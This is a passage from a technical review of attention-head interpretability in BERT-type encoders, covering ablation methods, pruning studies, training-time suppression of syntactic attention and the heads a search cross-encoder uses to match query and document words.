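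Halevi and colleagues took the outputs before the output projection, so the dot products also depend on arbitrary coordinates. Multiplying each output by $W_O$ first would fix this. Subtracting the head's mean output would remove the value bias and any constant vector from a sink, both of which shift the similarity of every pair. Reporting cosines alongside dot products would then show how much of each result comes from the vectors' lengths.

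The change across layers is harder to attribute to the heads. Neighboring tokens may already have similar hidden states when they enter a layer. A head that mostly copied each token's own value would then show high similarities near the diagonal. Comparing the similarities before and after the head would show what it adds. Halevi and colleagues also didn't remove any head, so their results don't show whether BERT uses the similar outputs that head 8 produces for repeated words.

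## Testing a head's function by removing or suppressing it

Head 8-10 in BERT attends from direct objects to their verbs. If BERT relies on this head, removing it should make the model worse at restoring the hidden verb in "She ___ the tulips" but do much less harm when the hidden word is "the". Researchers need to make such predictions before removing heads, because with 144 heads and dozens of tasks, some head will always matter for something.

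### What the test has to compare

Write $\Delta$ for the fall in the log-probability of the correct answer when a head is missing. A head with a specific function should have a larger gap between a target behavior and a control behavior than other heads do:

$$\left(\Delta_{\text{target}} - \Delta_{\text{control}}\right)_{\text{head}} > \left(\Delta_{\text{target}} - \Delta_{\text{control}}\right)_{\text{other heads}}$$

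*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) made this comparison in GPT-2 small, a decoder that also has 144 heads. The target task was to finish a repeated list of four words, and the control task was to add two numbers. Huang used half of the list examples to pick the five heads with the largest effects, then measured those heads again on the other half. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which multiplies its probability by 0.66. The average drop was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers.

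These five heads clearly matter for copying, but they also matter for other things, since removing them lowered the log-probability of correct sums by about 0.27. The gap of 0.139 between the two tasks was wider than for most random sets of heads (p = 0.078), but it shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274) when Huang repeated the experiment with more examples. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the chosen heads passed this test. However, addition is a weak control task because GPT-2 never got a sum right, and a task the model can do would be more informative.

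The addition task also shows why accuracy is a poor measure here. Accuracy on addition was already 0%, so removing a head could not lower it. On copying, accuracy was 99.5%, and removing a head could make the model much less confident without changing its answer. Log-probability can measure the damage in both cases.

The code that removes a head also needs checking. Huang found an existing program that zeroed a head-sized block of values after the output projection had mixed the heads' outputs, so it removed part of every head's output. Its results barely correlated with those of the correct method (0.057), and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The same mistake is possible in BERT, because its layers have the same structure.

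### Zero, mean and uniform-attention ablation

In the notation used earlier for a head's output, the head adds $h_i = \sum_j a_{ij} f(x_j)$ to token $i$. Researchers have replaced this vector in three main ways:

$$\text{zero: } h_i \to 0 \qquad \text{mean: } h_i \to \bar h \qquad \text{uniform: } h_i \to \frac{1}{n}\sum_j f(x_j)$$

Here $\bar h$ is the head's average contribution over many texts, and $n$ is the number of tokens in the input. Suppose a head adds the vector (4, 0) to each direct object, and direct objects make up a tenth of all tokens. The other tokens attend to [SEP], whose transformed vector is zero in this head, so the head adds nothing to them. Let the average of $f(x_j)$ over the text be (1, 2).

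| Version of the head | Added to an object | Added to any other token |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | (4, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Zero ablation | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Mean ablation | (0.4, 0) | (0.4, 0) |
| Uniform attention | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |

Zero ablation works best in this example because it removes the signal at objects and doesn't change other tokens. But if the head's value bias added (0, 3) to every token, zero ablation would remove this constant everywhere, and later layers would receive hidden states unlike those in training. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) and Huang both give this as a limitation of their own zero ablations. The result is also partly arbitrary, because the same constant could be in the layer's output bias instead, where zero ablation would not remove it.

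Mean ablation keeps the constant, wherever it is stored. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes the method as a way to reduce the risk of unusual activations. Some risk remains because the average may be a vector that the head never produces, like (0.4, 0) in the table. The average also depends on the texts used to compute it.

Uniform attention keeps the constant too, but it can make an idle head active. In the example, the 90% of tokens that used to receive nothing now receive a vector, so a fall in performance might come from the added noise rather than the lost function. Uniform attention also hardly changes the heads in BERT's lower layers that already spread their attention broadly, so those heads will look dispensable whatever they contribute.

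BERT rescales each token's vector through layer normalization after adding the heads' contributions, so all three methods also change the size of everything else in the sum.

### The pruning studies of 2019

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, used zero ablation on a BERT-base model fine-tuned for MNLI, the sentence-implication task. Removing a single head usually made little difference to accuracy and sometimes raised it. They then removed all but the best head from one layer at a time. Depending on the layer, accuracy changed by anything from a gain of 0.10 percentage points to a loss of 0.96, and no change was statistically significant at the 1% level.

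The other 11 layers were intact in that experiment. To prune heads across the whole model, Michel and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a number $\xi_h$, which is 1 in the ordinary model and 0 when the head is gone. They ranked the heads by how sensitive the loss is to this number:

$$I_h = E\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

The ranking uses an absolute value so that texts on which a head helps don't cancel out texts on which it hurts. When heads were removed from BERT starting with the lowest-ranked, accuracy on MNLI didn't noticeably fall until about 40% were gone. On three other tasks, the figure was 50% to 60%. Past 40%, MNLI accuracy dropped sharply, so although most heads can be removed individually, they can't all be removed together.

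Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, pruned attention heads from the encoder of an English-to-Russian translation model. They gave each of the encoder's 48 heads a gate that could close, added a penalty for open gates and continued training the encoder. With 10 heads left, the model lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations. On film subtitles, the model stayed within 0.25 points of its full score with 4 heads.

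The heads that remained longest during pruning were mostly ones Voita and colleagues could describe, such as positional heads and heads that follow syntactic relations. A model pruned to 17 heads still had every function they had identified. With fewer heads, some positional heads also began to track syntactic relations. The encoder was still learning during pruning, so the remaining heads show which functions translation needs, but not necessarily what each head did before.

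This result hasn't clearly held for BERT. *When BERT Plays the Lottery* found almost no relation between whether a head survived pruning and whether its attention pattern was potentially linguistic. Citing that work, Rogers and colleagues concluded that it isn't true that most of the important heads are even potentially interpretable.

Kovaleva and colleagues instead disabled heads by making their attention uniform, in BERT models fine-tuned for seven tasks. In every task, disabling some heads improved performance and disabling others reduced it. The largest gain from disabling a single head ranged from 0.1% to 1.2% across tasks. Disabling the first layer raised accuracy by 3.2% on RTE, a smaller task of the same kind as MNLI. They took this as a sign that some of BERT's heads are unnecessary.

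The gains are less impressive than they look. RTE's validation set has 277 examples, so the 3.2% gain is nine more correct answers, and it comes from the best of 12 layers. Kovaleva and colleagues also found that disabling a random head helped on average in two tasks, which choosing the best head can't explain. But all these comparisons use the same score for the intact model. If that score was slightly low by chance, most changes to the model would look like improvements.

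### Why an easily described head can be dispensable

Kovaleva and colleagues found two heads that seemed to link words like "agitated" to the person they describe. Disabling either one did not lower accuracy on any of their tasks, so they concluded that fine-tuned BERT doesn't rely on this information. That conclusion holds only for the tasks they tried, none of which was designed to depend on such links. BERT may still need the links to predict masked words. The two heads may also compensate for each other, which disabling one at a time can't detect.

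Suppose a later layer recognizes a direct object when it receives a signal of at least 1, and heads A and B each supply 1. Removing either head alone changes nothing, but if both are removed, the layer no longer recognizes the object. Kadem and Zheng point out that a head's importance in such a case depends on what else is present, so it isn't a property of the head itself.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) gives an example from a small language model other than BERT. Four first-layer heads supported a task on which the model was 84.3% accurate. Removing them one at a time left accuracy between 59.6% and 83.1%. These four drops add up to about 37 percentage points, but removing the heads together lowered accuracy by 69 points, to 15.1%. Removing four other heads from the same layer as a control left accuracy at 84.7%. The model's general loss on text rose by a similar amount in both cases,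 so the damage to the task was specific to the chosen heads.

Some heads may be redundant because the model has more heads than features to detect. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) found that, in a simplified mathematical model, about one head per hidden feature was enough and the rest could be removed without much loss. This result applies only loosely to BERT because the attention layers studied used modified versions of softmax that let irrelevant heads contribute little.

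Ablation can also make a useless head look essential. If head A adds 2 to some component and head B subtracts 2, the pair contributes nothing. Removing A leaves an uncanceled −2, which later layers may never have received before. In their 2023 study of BERT's training, Chen and colleagues raise this possibility for heads that were useful early in training but no longer are. Removing groups of heads as well as single ones helps expose both errors, though BERT has 10,296 possible pairs.

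### Head removal in encoders since 2025

Two studies from 2026 removed heads from newer encoders, and both found small effects. In *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability*, Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) studied a DeBERTa classifier that detects prompt injections (texts written to hijack a language model). They scored each head by how far its output pushes the decision towards one answer and how much it contributes to the hidden states, then removed the top six heads.

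Removing heads lowered the classifier's F1 score of about 0.912 by at most 0.015, whichever scoring method Bouger and colleagues used to choose them. They suggest that other heads compensate. They also say that removing heads chosen for one kind of decision hurts that kind of decision, but the figures support this only for attacks. Without the six heads with the highest combined scores on correctly classified attacks, the classifier detected 257 fewer attacks out of about 10,000 and did slightly better on harmless texts. Without the six chosen for harmless texts, it correctly classified 9 fewer harmless texts and 138 fewer attacks. The experiment didn't remove randomly chosen heads for comparison, so it's unclear how unusual even the larger losses are.

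Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, tested Geneformer, a BERT-type encoder that reads the genes active in a cell instead of words. In some of its 324 heads, attention matches known links between genes and their regulators. Kendiukhov removed up to 50 of these regulatory heads and measured how well the model predicted which genes respond when another gene is turned down. The score stayed between 0.701 and 0.704, where 0.5 is chance, and no change was significant. Giving the leading regulatory heads uniform attention also had no effect. Removing 20 random heads, however, lowered the score significantly, to 0.697.

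Kendiukhov concludes that the regulatory heads matter less than random ones, but the result may instead reflect which layers the heads came from. The score with all heads intact, 0.704, equals the score reported for predictions from layer 13's attention weights. If the experiment used those weights, changes to later layers could not affect the score. This would explain why removing all 18 heads of layer 14 did not change it at all. Attention matched the known links best in late layers, so many of the regulatory heads were probably in layers too late to affect the score, while the random heads came from every layer. Kendiukhov did check that the interventions changed the model's hidden states and outputs, but that doesn't show that they could change the score. Random heads from the same layers as the regulatory heads would have been a fairer control.

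### Suppressing syntactic attention during training

Removing a head from a finished model shows whether that model can cope without it. It doesn't show whether the model needed the head to learn what it knows. Chen and colleagues addressed that question by discouraging syntactic attention while BERT was training. They parsed the training text and added a penalty to the usual loss for restoring masked words:

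$$L = L_{\text{mask}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \left(\max_h a^{(h)}_{ij} + \max_h a^{(h)}_{ji}\right)$$

The sum covers every pair of words that the parse links. For each pair, the penalty uses the highest attention weight in each direction across all 144 heads. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses attention between linked words, a negative one promotes it, and zero gives ordinary BERT.

In ordinary training, syntactic attention jumped at the start of a steep fall in the loss, between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps, and grammatical ability began to rise shortly afterwards. Chen and colleagues measured this ability with BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". BERT gets a pair right when it scores the grammatical sentence higher, so guessing would get 50%.

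The order of the two jumps suggests that grammatical ability depends on syntactic attention. Training models with the penalty tests this. The table gives results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three random starts.

| Syntactic attention | Loss on masked words | GLUE average | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
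| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Suppressing syntactic attention throughout training prevented the sudden rise in grammatical ability. The suppressed models still scored 67%, keeping about 70% of ordinary BERT's advantage over guessing, so Chen and colleagues' claim that syntactic attention is necessary for complex grammar is a little too strong. Some syntactic attention seems to help, but promoting it didn't improve grammar at all and made the model worse at restoring masked words.

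Briefly suppressing syntactic attention at the start of training gave the lowest loss. Chen and colleagues think syntactic attention is a simple strategy that competes with others, and that delaying it gives the others a chance to develop. The suppressed models had their own early improvement at around 6,000 steps and learned sooner to use distant context. Lifting the penalty during that improvement produced the worst models, and when it was lifted much later, the jump in syntactic attention never happened. The benefit of brief suppression was small, at 0.02 in the loss with standard errors of 0.01, and it stopped being significant with longer training.

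This experiment has two advantages over ablating a finished model. The suppressed BERT had 100,000 training steps to learn grammar another way, so its lower score can't come from removing a component that the rest of the model had come to rely on. The experiment can also test whether one change in training depends on another. When Chen and colleagues shifted the jump in syntactic attention to a different time, the jump in grammatical ability still came after it.

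A head's importance can change during training, so an ablation result describes the head only at the stage when it was tested. *Marginals Before Conditionals* removed heads from a small four-layer transformer at several points in training. Before a sudden improvement in the model's performance, removing any one head raised the loss by less than 0.02. During the improvement, removing one first-layer head raised it by 1.41, and the other heads in that layer mattered almost as much. Afterwards, removing any one first-layer head raised the loss by between 3.1 and 3.7.

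### What else the penalty may disturb

The penalty applies to any head that attends strongly between linked words, regardless of why. Linked words are often neighbors, so the penalty also discourages attending to the next token. Since it uses the maximum over all heads, the model can reduce it only by weakening the link in every head where it is strong. If a 512-token input contains 400 linked pairs, the penalty can reach 0.8 at the $\lambda$ that Chen and colleagues used for early suppression, compared with a loss of about 2 for the masked words.

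Chen and colleagues' own measurements suggest that positional attention did change. In the suppressed models, the distance between two tokens predicted the attention between them less accurately. The attention weights also had higher entropy, which means that attention was spread more evenly, although Chen and colleagues interpret this as a continued focus on a few tokens. The models may have done worse on grammar because they lost some of their ability to track neighboring words.

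Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the true cause might be something closely tied to syntactic attention. They answer that their penalty is narrowly targeted and that the two jumps kept their order when the timing changed. But anything else the penalty delays, such as attention to neighbors, would shift along with syntactic attention. A good control would penalize attention between unlinked words the same distances apart. Because the penalty acts on all heads at once, even a perfect control would not show what head 8-10 contributes.

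### Whether a head's role carries over to retrained models

Training BERT from different random weights produces different models. Head numbers don't correspond across these models, because swapping two heads in a layer, along with their slices of the output projection, leaves the computation unchanged. A claim about head 8-10 therefore concerns one set of published weights. To find that head's counterpart in another BERT, researchers have to look for a head that behaves the same way.

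Fine-tuned copies of a BERT model start with the same heads. Kovaleva and colleagues compared attention before and after fine-tuning and found that the last two layers changed most in all but one task. A label given to a head in the original model should therefore be more likely to hold after fine-tuning if the head is in an earlier layer, though a head can keep its attention pattern and still become less important.

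Heads with similar attention may not be equally important in retrained models. The evidence is that Chen and colleagues found no correlation between syntactic attention and syntactic ability across 25 BERTs with different random starts. They report $R^2$ values of −317 and −2,821. A regression line can't produce such values on the data it was fitted to, so the conclusion rests on the scatterplots. With 25 models, the study could also easily miss a true correlation of 0.3.

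This is consistent with the suppression experiment, because all 25 models had learned syntactic attention, and differences above a sufficient level may not matter. When Chen and colleagues promoted syntactic attention, grammatical ability jumped before the attention had finished rising, which hints at such a threshold. Still, the comparison doesn't support assuming that a head matters in one BERT because a similar-looking head matters in another. Testing that assumption would mean finding the best direct-object head in each of the 25 models, removing it and comparing the damage.

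### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace reported that attention weights often disagreed with gradients about which words mattered. They also found that very different weights could lead to nearly the same prediction, and argued that the original weights therefore can't be the explanation.

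Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace's experiment adjusted each text's weights freely, whereas a trained model has to produce its weights for all texts from one set of parameters. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), the alternative weights did not perform as reliably as the learned ones. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) summarizes another part of the reply as saying that attention may offer one explanation, but not the only one.

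Both arguments apply to a single BERT head. On long inputs, many sets of attention weights give the same head output, which supports Jain and Wallace. But the head's queries and keys limit which weights it can produce, which supports Wiegreffe and Pinter.

However, the original experiments are a poor guide to BERT. *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms* (2023) notes that Jain and Wallace tested simple recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time. These networks had one attention layer just before the output, so it was surprising that changing the weights made so little difference. When researchers alter one head in BERT, 143 others remain, and the prediction may stay the same only because those heads supply the same information.

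### Labels that change with the dataset

A head's label can also depend on the texts used to find it. This problem has been shown for BERT's neurons, the individual components of its hidden states. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that gave the highest values of a component in the last layer's [CLS] vector. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a set of online questions were about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described events on particular dates, and those from novels included people taking out a document, a business card and a walkie-talkie.

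Annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of ten sentences that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of random sets. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. This average probably comes from few neurons, since the paper's table includes only 25 sets of sentences for neurons, or about six neurons if each was checked on every dataset. More worryingly, random directions in the hidden state produced patterns 82% of the time. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences farthest along almost any direction will tend to have something in common.

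Many head labels come from inspecting the strongest examples in one collection of text, the same procedure Bolukbasi and colleagues used, though they did not study attention heads. A head that appears to link dates to events in Wikipedia might do something broader that looks quite different in fiction. Researchers can guard against this by choosing a label on one dataset and testing its predictions on others.

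The effects of ablation also need to be checked across tasks and datasets. Kovaleva and colleagues found that the textual similarity task STS-B and the entailment task RTE both depended on the same two heads, one in layer 2 and one in layer 4, which attended to words that appeared in both sentences. They found no similarly clear explanation for the important heads in their other tasks. Michel and colleagues repeated their single-head ablations on a second MNLI test set, drawn from different kinds of text. The effects on the two sets had a correlation above 0.5, and the heads that mattered most on one tended to matter on the other. But both sets test the same fine-tuned model on the same task, so this is about the easiest case for a head's importance to carry over.

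## Heads that match words between a search query and a document

Researchers have mostly applied attention maps, weight matrices and ablation to different heads in different models. In search ranking, however, two research groups have between them used all three methods on the heads of one small encoder, and one of the groups has compared that encoder with two larger models.

### Cross-encoders and BM25

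A cross-encoder reads a search query and a document together and outputs a relevance score. Its input has the form [CLS] search query [SEP] document [SEP]. After the last layer, a small classifier turns the hidden state of [CLS] into the score, so anything in the text that affects the score must reach [CLS] through attention heads.

The short list that a cross-encoder reorders often comes from BM25, a classical formula that counts words. It gives a document $d$ the score

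$$\sum_{t} \text{IDF}(t)\, \frac{\text{TF}(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{\text{TF}(t,d) + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

The sum runs over the words $t$ in the search query. TF, the term frequency, is the number of times the word occurs in the document. IDF, the inverse document frequency, is higher for words that occur in fewer documents. The document's length is $|d|$, the average document length is avgdl, and $k_1$ and $b$ are adjustable settings.

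With $k_1$ = 0.9 and $b$ = 0.4, one occurrence of a word in a document of average length adds 1.00 times its IDF. Two occurrences together add 1.31 times and three add 1.46 times, and the total can never exceed 1.90 times. This levelling off is called saturation. In a document twice as long, a single occurrence adds only 0.84 times the IDF.

In *Pathway to Relevance*, Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025) argue that a cross-encoder computes something like BM25, except that it also counts words with related meanings. They studied a MiniLM model trained on MS MARCO, a collection of web searches. The model has 12 layers of 12 heads, like BERT-base, but its hidden states have 384 components, so each head works with 32. Layers and heads are numbered from 0 here, so head 4-9 is the tenth head of the fifth layer.

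### Path patching

Lu and colleagues began with pairs of documents that differ by one word. For a search query about Quebec, the baseline document might be "Quebec is a small city in Canada", and the other version adds a second "Quebec" at the end. In another set of pairs, the added word, such as "Toronto", is only related to the query.

They then used path patching to find out which heads carry the effect of the extra word to the score. The method takes four runs of the model:

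1. Run the baseline document and store what every component outputs.
2. Do the same for the document with the extra word.
3. Run the baseline again, but give one head (the sender) its output from the second run. Hold everything else at its baseline value except one later component (the receiver), and store the receiver's new value.
4. Run the baseline once more with the receiver's new value in place, and measure how much the score changes.

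Path patching isolates the direct path between two components by holding the other components fixed. Suppose an extra word raises head A's output by 1, which adds 1 to the score directly and another 2 through a later head B. Activation patching, which replaces A's output and lets the rest of the model respond, would raise the score by 3. Path patching would separate this into 1 for the direct path from A to the score and 2 for the path through B.

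The first receiver is the score. The heads that affect it most become the next receivers, and the search works backwards through the model. Unlike zero or mean ablation, patching gives a head an output that it produces on a similar text and measures the effect of one specific change.

### The route from a match to the score

The search found three groups of heads.

| Heads | Main attention pattern | Proposed role |
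|---|---|---|
| One in each of layers 0 to 4 (0-8, 1-7, 2-1, 3-1, 4-9), five in layers 5 to 7 (5-7, 5-9, 6-3, 6-5, 7-9) and three in layer 8 (8-0, 8-1, 8-8) | From a token to identical or similar tokens | Find matches |
| 8-10, 9-11 | From all search query tokens to the one or two rarest | Spread the match signal over the search query |
| 10-1, 10-4, 10-7, 10-10 | From [CLS] to search query tokens | Gather relevance in [CLS] |

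[CLS] therefore gets most of its information about the document indirectly, from search query tokens that have already received the match signal. BM25 has no equivalent of the middle group, since it scores each word of the search query separately.

A preprint of the same study, *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25* (Lu, Chen and Eickhoff, 2025), gives the correlation between a word's rarity and its attention from [CLS] for each of the four heads that gather relevance. It was 0.878 for head 10-1, 0.780 for 10-4, 0.798 for 10-7 and 0.206 for 10-10. The preprint describes 10-10 as attending more to common words, but a positive correlation means that it attends slightly more to rare ones.

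The model seems to process exact and related words through mostly the same heads. Across heads, the effects of the two kinds of extra word on the score had a correlation of 0.99, although a few heads with very large effects can produce a correlation this high on their own. For the heads one step further back, the correlation is 1.0 in the preprint but 0.83 in the published version, so the overlap is less complete than the preprint suggested.

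### Testing the 13 matching heads

If these heads match words by similarity, a search query token should attend more to document tokens whose vocabulary vectors resemble its own. The average correlation between attention weight and cosine similarity was 0.500 for the 13 heads and 0.132 for the others. Lu and colleagues picked the 13 heads by patching rather than by their attention, so this comparison avoids the bias of searching many heads for the best match to a label.

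However, the correlation doesn't show that the heads respond to related words. If one of ten document tokens were identical to the search word and the other nine had cosine similarities to it between 0.2 and 0.4, a head that attended only to the identical token would have a correlation of about 0.94. Repeating the calculation without identical pairs would test whether the heads match words by meaning.

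Mean ablation of all 13 heads lowered the mean score for documents with an extra exact match from 5.146 to −4.394, equivalent to a drop in the probability of relevance from 99.4% to 1.2%. For documents with an extra related word, the mean score fell from −1.998 to −4.611, or from 11.9% to 1.0%. The two groups ended up with almost the same score, as one would expect if the model no longer detected matches of either kind.

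But removing 9% of the model's heads might lower scores whatever those heads do, and Lu and colleagues don't compare the result with removing 13 other heads from the same layers. If the heads detect matches, ablating them should remove most of the gap between the documents with the extra word and their baselines, but they report results only for the documents with the extra word. The two sets of documents also probably differ in other ways, since their starting scores differ by more than 7 points even though the published examples of both kinds add one word to the same sentence.

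### Saturation and length

Lu and colleagues report that the matching heads also reflect saturation and document length. Some of this follows from the softmax alone. Suppose a search query token has the same attention score $s$ with each of $n$ copies of itself in the document, and let $R$ be the sum of the exponentials for all other tokens in the input. The copies together get the attention weight

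$$\frac{n e^{s}}{n e^{s} + R} = \frac{n}{n + R e^{-s}}$$

Apart from the constant factor $k_1 + 1$, this has the same form as the fraction in BM25, with $n$ as the term frequency. If $Re^{-s}$ is 1, one copy gets 0.50 of the attention, two get 0.67 and three get 0.75, so each extra copy adds less. Every additional token in the document increases $R$, which lowers these weights, much as BM25 penalizes long documents. A head that matches identical words would therefore show both effects even if training had never rewarded either.

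To test saturation, Lu and colleagues took five-sentence documents that used a pronoun in place of the search word, then put the word back one sentence at a time. In most matching heads, attention to the word rose sharply with the first occurrence and only slightly after that, as the formula predicts.

The evidence on length is contradictory. According to the published paper's main text, attention fell when the researchers added irrelevant sentences, but according to its appendix and the preprint, attention rose, both to matching words and to others. If the attention scores stay fixed, extra text can only lower the weight on a given token, so a rise would have to come from changes in the scores or from how the researchers normalized their sums.

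### A rarity signal in the vocabulary vectors

Lu and colleagues found information about how rare a word is in the model's vocabulary vectors, while the matching heads carry little of it. They applied singular value decomposition to the matrix of these vectors, and the strongest component assigns one number to each token. This number correlates with rarity in MS MARCO at −0.71, so it accounts for about half of the variation in rarity.

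They then changed the number for single words. For the search query "computer science department number", they scored two artificial documents, "computer computer computer" and "science science science". Making "computer" look rarer raised the first document's score more than the second's, and making it look more common did the opposite, apart from small reversals at some settings. In head 10-1, [CLS] also attended more to "computer" when the word looked rarer.

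The model evidently responds to this number, but perhaps not only as a measure of importance. The edit changes the vector for "computer" in both the document and the search query, so it could also strengthen the match between them. On unedited text, the matching heads seem to carry little information about rarity. Their attention correlated with the number at only 0.143, and patching from them to the query vectors of the layer 10 heads barely changed the score. Editing a different component by the same amount would be a useful control.

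### Rebuilding the score

To test the whole account, Lu and colleagues tried to predict the cross-encoder's scores from the parts they had found. For each search query token $i$, let $r_i$ be its rarity number with the sign reversed, and let $m_i$ be the attention it gives to the document in the 13 matching heads, added up with a learned weight for each head. The prediction is

$$\text{score} \approx c + \sum_i \left(\alpha_i r_i + \beta_i m_i + \gamma_i r_i m_i\right)$$

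The last term corresponds to BM25's product of rarity and frequency. The researchers fitted a separate regression for each query length, using 278,194 query-document pairs from 12 datasets, and tested it on held-out pairs. The regressions' predictions had a median correlation of 0.84 with the cross-encoder's scores, compared with 0.46 for BM25.

The comparison favors the regression because it was fitted to the cross-encoder's scores, which BM25 was not designed to predict. Also, $r_i$ is the same for every document paired with a given search query, so it can help predict which queries get high scores overall, but by itself it can't affect the order of the documents. Within each list, the median rank correlation with the cross-encoder was 0.76 for the reconstruction and 0.46 for BM25.

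The matching term $m_i$ also counts attention to any word in the document, not only to matching words. Attention weights sum to 1, so a token's total attention to the document is 1 minus its attention to the search query and the special tokens. If "Quebec" attended strongly to an unrelated word in the document, $m_i$ would be just as high as for a real match. The term measures matching only to the extent that these heads give the document little attention when it contains no match.

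The weakest result is for ranking. The usual measure, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant documents are near the top of the first ten.

| Ranking by | Median nDCG@10 | Mean nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-encoder | 0.500 | 0.510 |
| BM25 | 0.500 | 0.527 |
| Reconstruction | 0.431 | 0.451 |
| Regression on random numbers | 0.356 | 0.350 |

Lu and colleagues describe the reconstruction as reaching 88.4% of the cross-encoder's performance. Random numbers reach 69% by the same calculation, so the reconstruction closes about 63% of the gap between random numbers and the cross-encoder.

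It also ranks documents worse than BM25, even though its order is closer to the cross-encoder's. The cross-encoder does no better than BM25 here, which is unusual. In *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues, 2026), the same model reranked 100 documents per search query and averaged 0.53 over ten datasets, against 0.41 for BM25. Lu and colleagues reranked only BM25's top ten documents, which left the model little room to improve on BM25's ranking.

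People use cross-encoders because they usually rank better than BM25, but the one in this test did not. The reconstruction shows that matching and rarity predict much of the model's score. The part they don't predict may be what usually makes the model better at judging relevance. Lu and colleagues suggest that this part comes from non-linear effects, other heads, feed-forward networks and knowledge from pretraining. Testing the reconstruction on search queries where the cross-encoder clearly beats BM25 would show how much of that advantage it captures.

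### The same question in larger models

Vast and colleagues studied the same MiniLM alongside MonoBERT-base and MonoBERT-large, two cross-encoders built on the original BERT. MonoBERT-large has 24 layers with 16 heads each. The researchers used four sets of web searches resembling the training data and six datasets from other domains, including finance, biomedicine and news.

To find matching heads, they took the highest attention weight from each search query token to any document token and averaged these weights over the search query. They compared this average between relevant and randomly chosen documents, then did the same for attention from the document to the search query. Heads with a large difference fell into two kinds, depending on whether the attended token was usually identical to the attending one. The table shows their examples.

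| Model | Identical tokens | Different tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 4-9, 7-9 | 9-2 |
| MonoBERT-base | 3-0, 4-3 | 8-2, 9-9 |
| MonoBERT-large | 11-13, 15-13 | 15-9, 17-9 |

In all three models, exact matching occurred mostly in early and middle layers, and matching between different tokens occurred mostly in later ones. The pattern was similar for familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text. The stages overlap, though, since MonoBERT-large has both kinds of head in layer 15. The "different tokens" category also includes pairs such as "city" and "cities", so it overstates how much matching depends on meaning.

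An experiment by Vast and colleagues supports the order of the stages. They blocked attention between document tokens, starting at the first layer and extending the block one layer at a time. Ranking quality fell little until the block reached about layer 7 in MiniLM and layer 9 in MonoBERT-large, though it fell earlier in MonoBERT-base. Early matching therefore seems to need little context, as one would expect if it matches identical tokens.

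Vast and colleagues' results on MiniLM agree closely with those of Lu and colleagues. Vast's group ranked heads by a gradient method that adds up each head's contribution as the input changes from filler tokens to real text. Eight of the top ten heads are among the 13 matching heads, when about one would be expected by chance. Six of those eight also stood out in the attention comparison. But none of the four layer 10 heads that gather relevance in [CLS] made the top ten. Both groups analyzed the same trained model, so the agreement supports their methods but doesn't show that another MiniLM would have the same heads.

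Vast and colleagues also trained switches that turn off attention between chosen parts of the input in each head. They could turn off about 91% of these connections in MiniLM, 85% in MonoBERT-base and 79% in MonoBERT-large without a statistically significant loss on any dataset, though all 12 scores on web searches fell slightly, by 0.01 to 0.03. In MiniLM, the remaining connections in layers 8 and 9 mostly carried information to the query, which fits the role that Lu and colleagues propose for heads 8-10 and 9-11.

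### When shared words are misleading

A document can share many words with a search query without answering it, so Vast and colleagues also compared relevant documents with irrelevant ones that a search system had retrieved. The differences in attention shrank in all three models. The leading heads in MiniLM and MonoBERT-base still distinguished the two kinds of document fairly well, but heads 11-13 and 15-13 in MonoBERT-large no longer stood out.

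Vast and colleagues conclude that word overlap tricks these heads. That description is not quite accurate for a head that matches identical words, because the words do appear in both the query and the document. They also kept only documents that the model had classified correctly, so the matches did not lead to wrong classifications in these cases. Other components must have outweighed the matches, and finding them would reveal more about how the model determines relevance than the matching heads do.

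Model size may not explain the difference, which Vast and colleagues attribute to training. MonoBERT-large was trained to judge one document at a time, while MonoBERT-base was trained to pick the relevant document out of eight, and MiniLM was probably also trained by comparing documents.

### Inactive attention to [CLS] and [SEP]

Much of the attention in these models goes to special tokens, as it does in BERT. An earlier workshop paper, *Understanding Matching Mechanisms in Cross-Encoders* (Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues, 2025), measured the effect of stopping one part of a MonoBERT model's input from attending to another. The intact model had an nDCG@10 of 0.81, compared with 0.48 for a random ranking.

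| Blocked attention | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| From any one part of the input to either [SEP] | 0.81–0.82 |
| From the search query to the document | 0.80 |
| From the document to the search query | 0.79 |
| From document tokens to one another | 0.67 |
| From [CLS] to everything | 0.48 |

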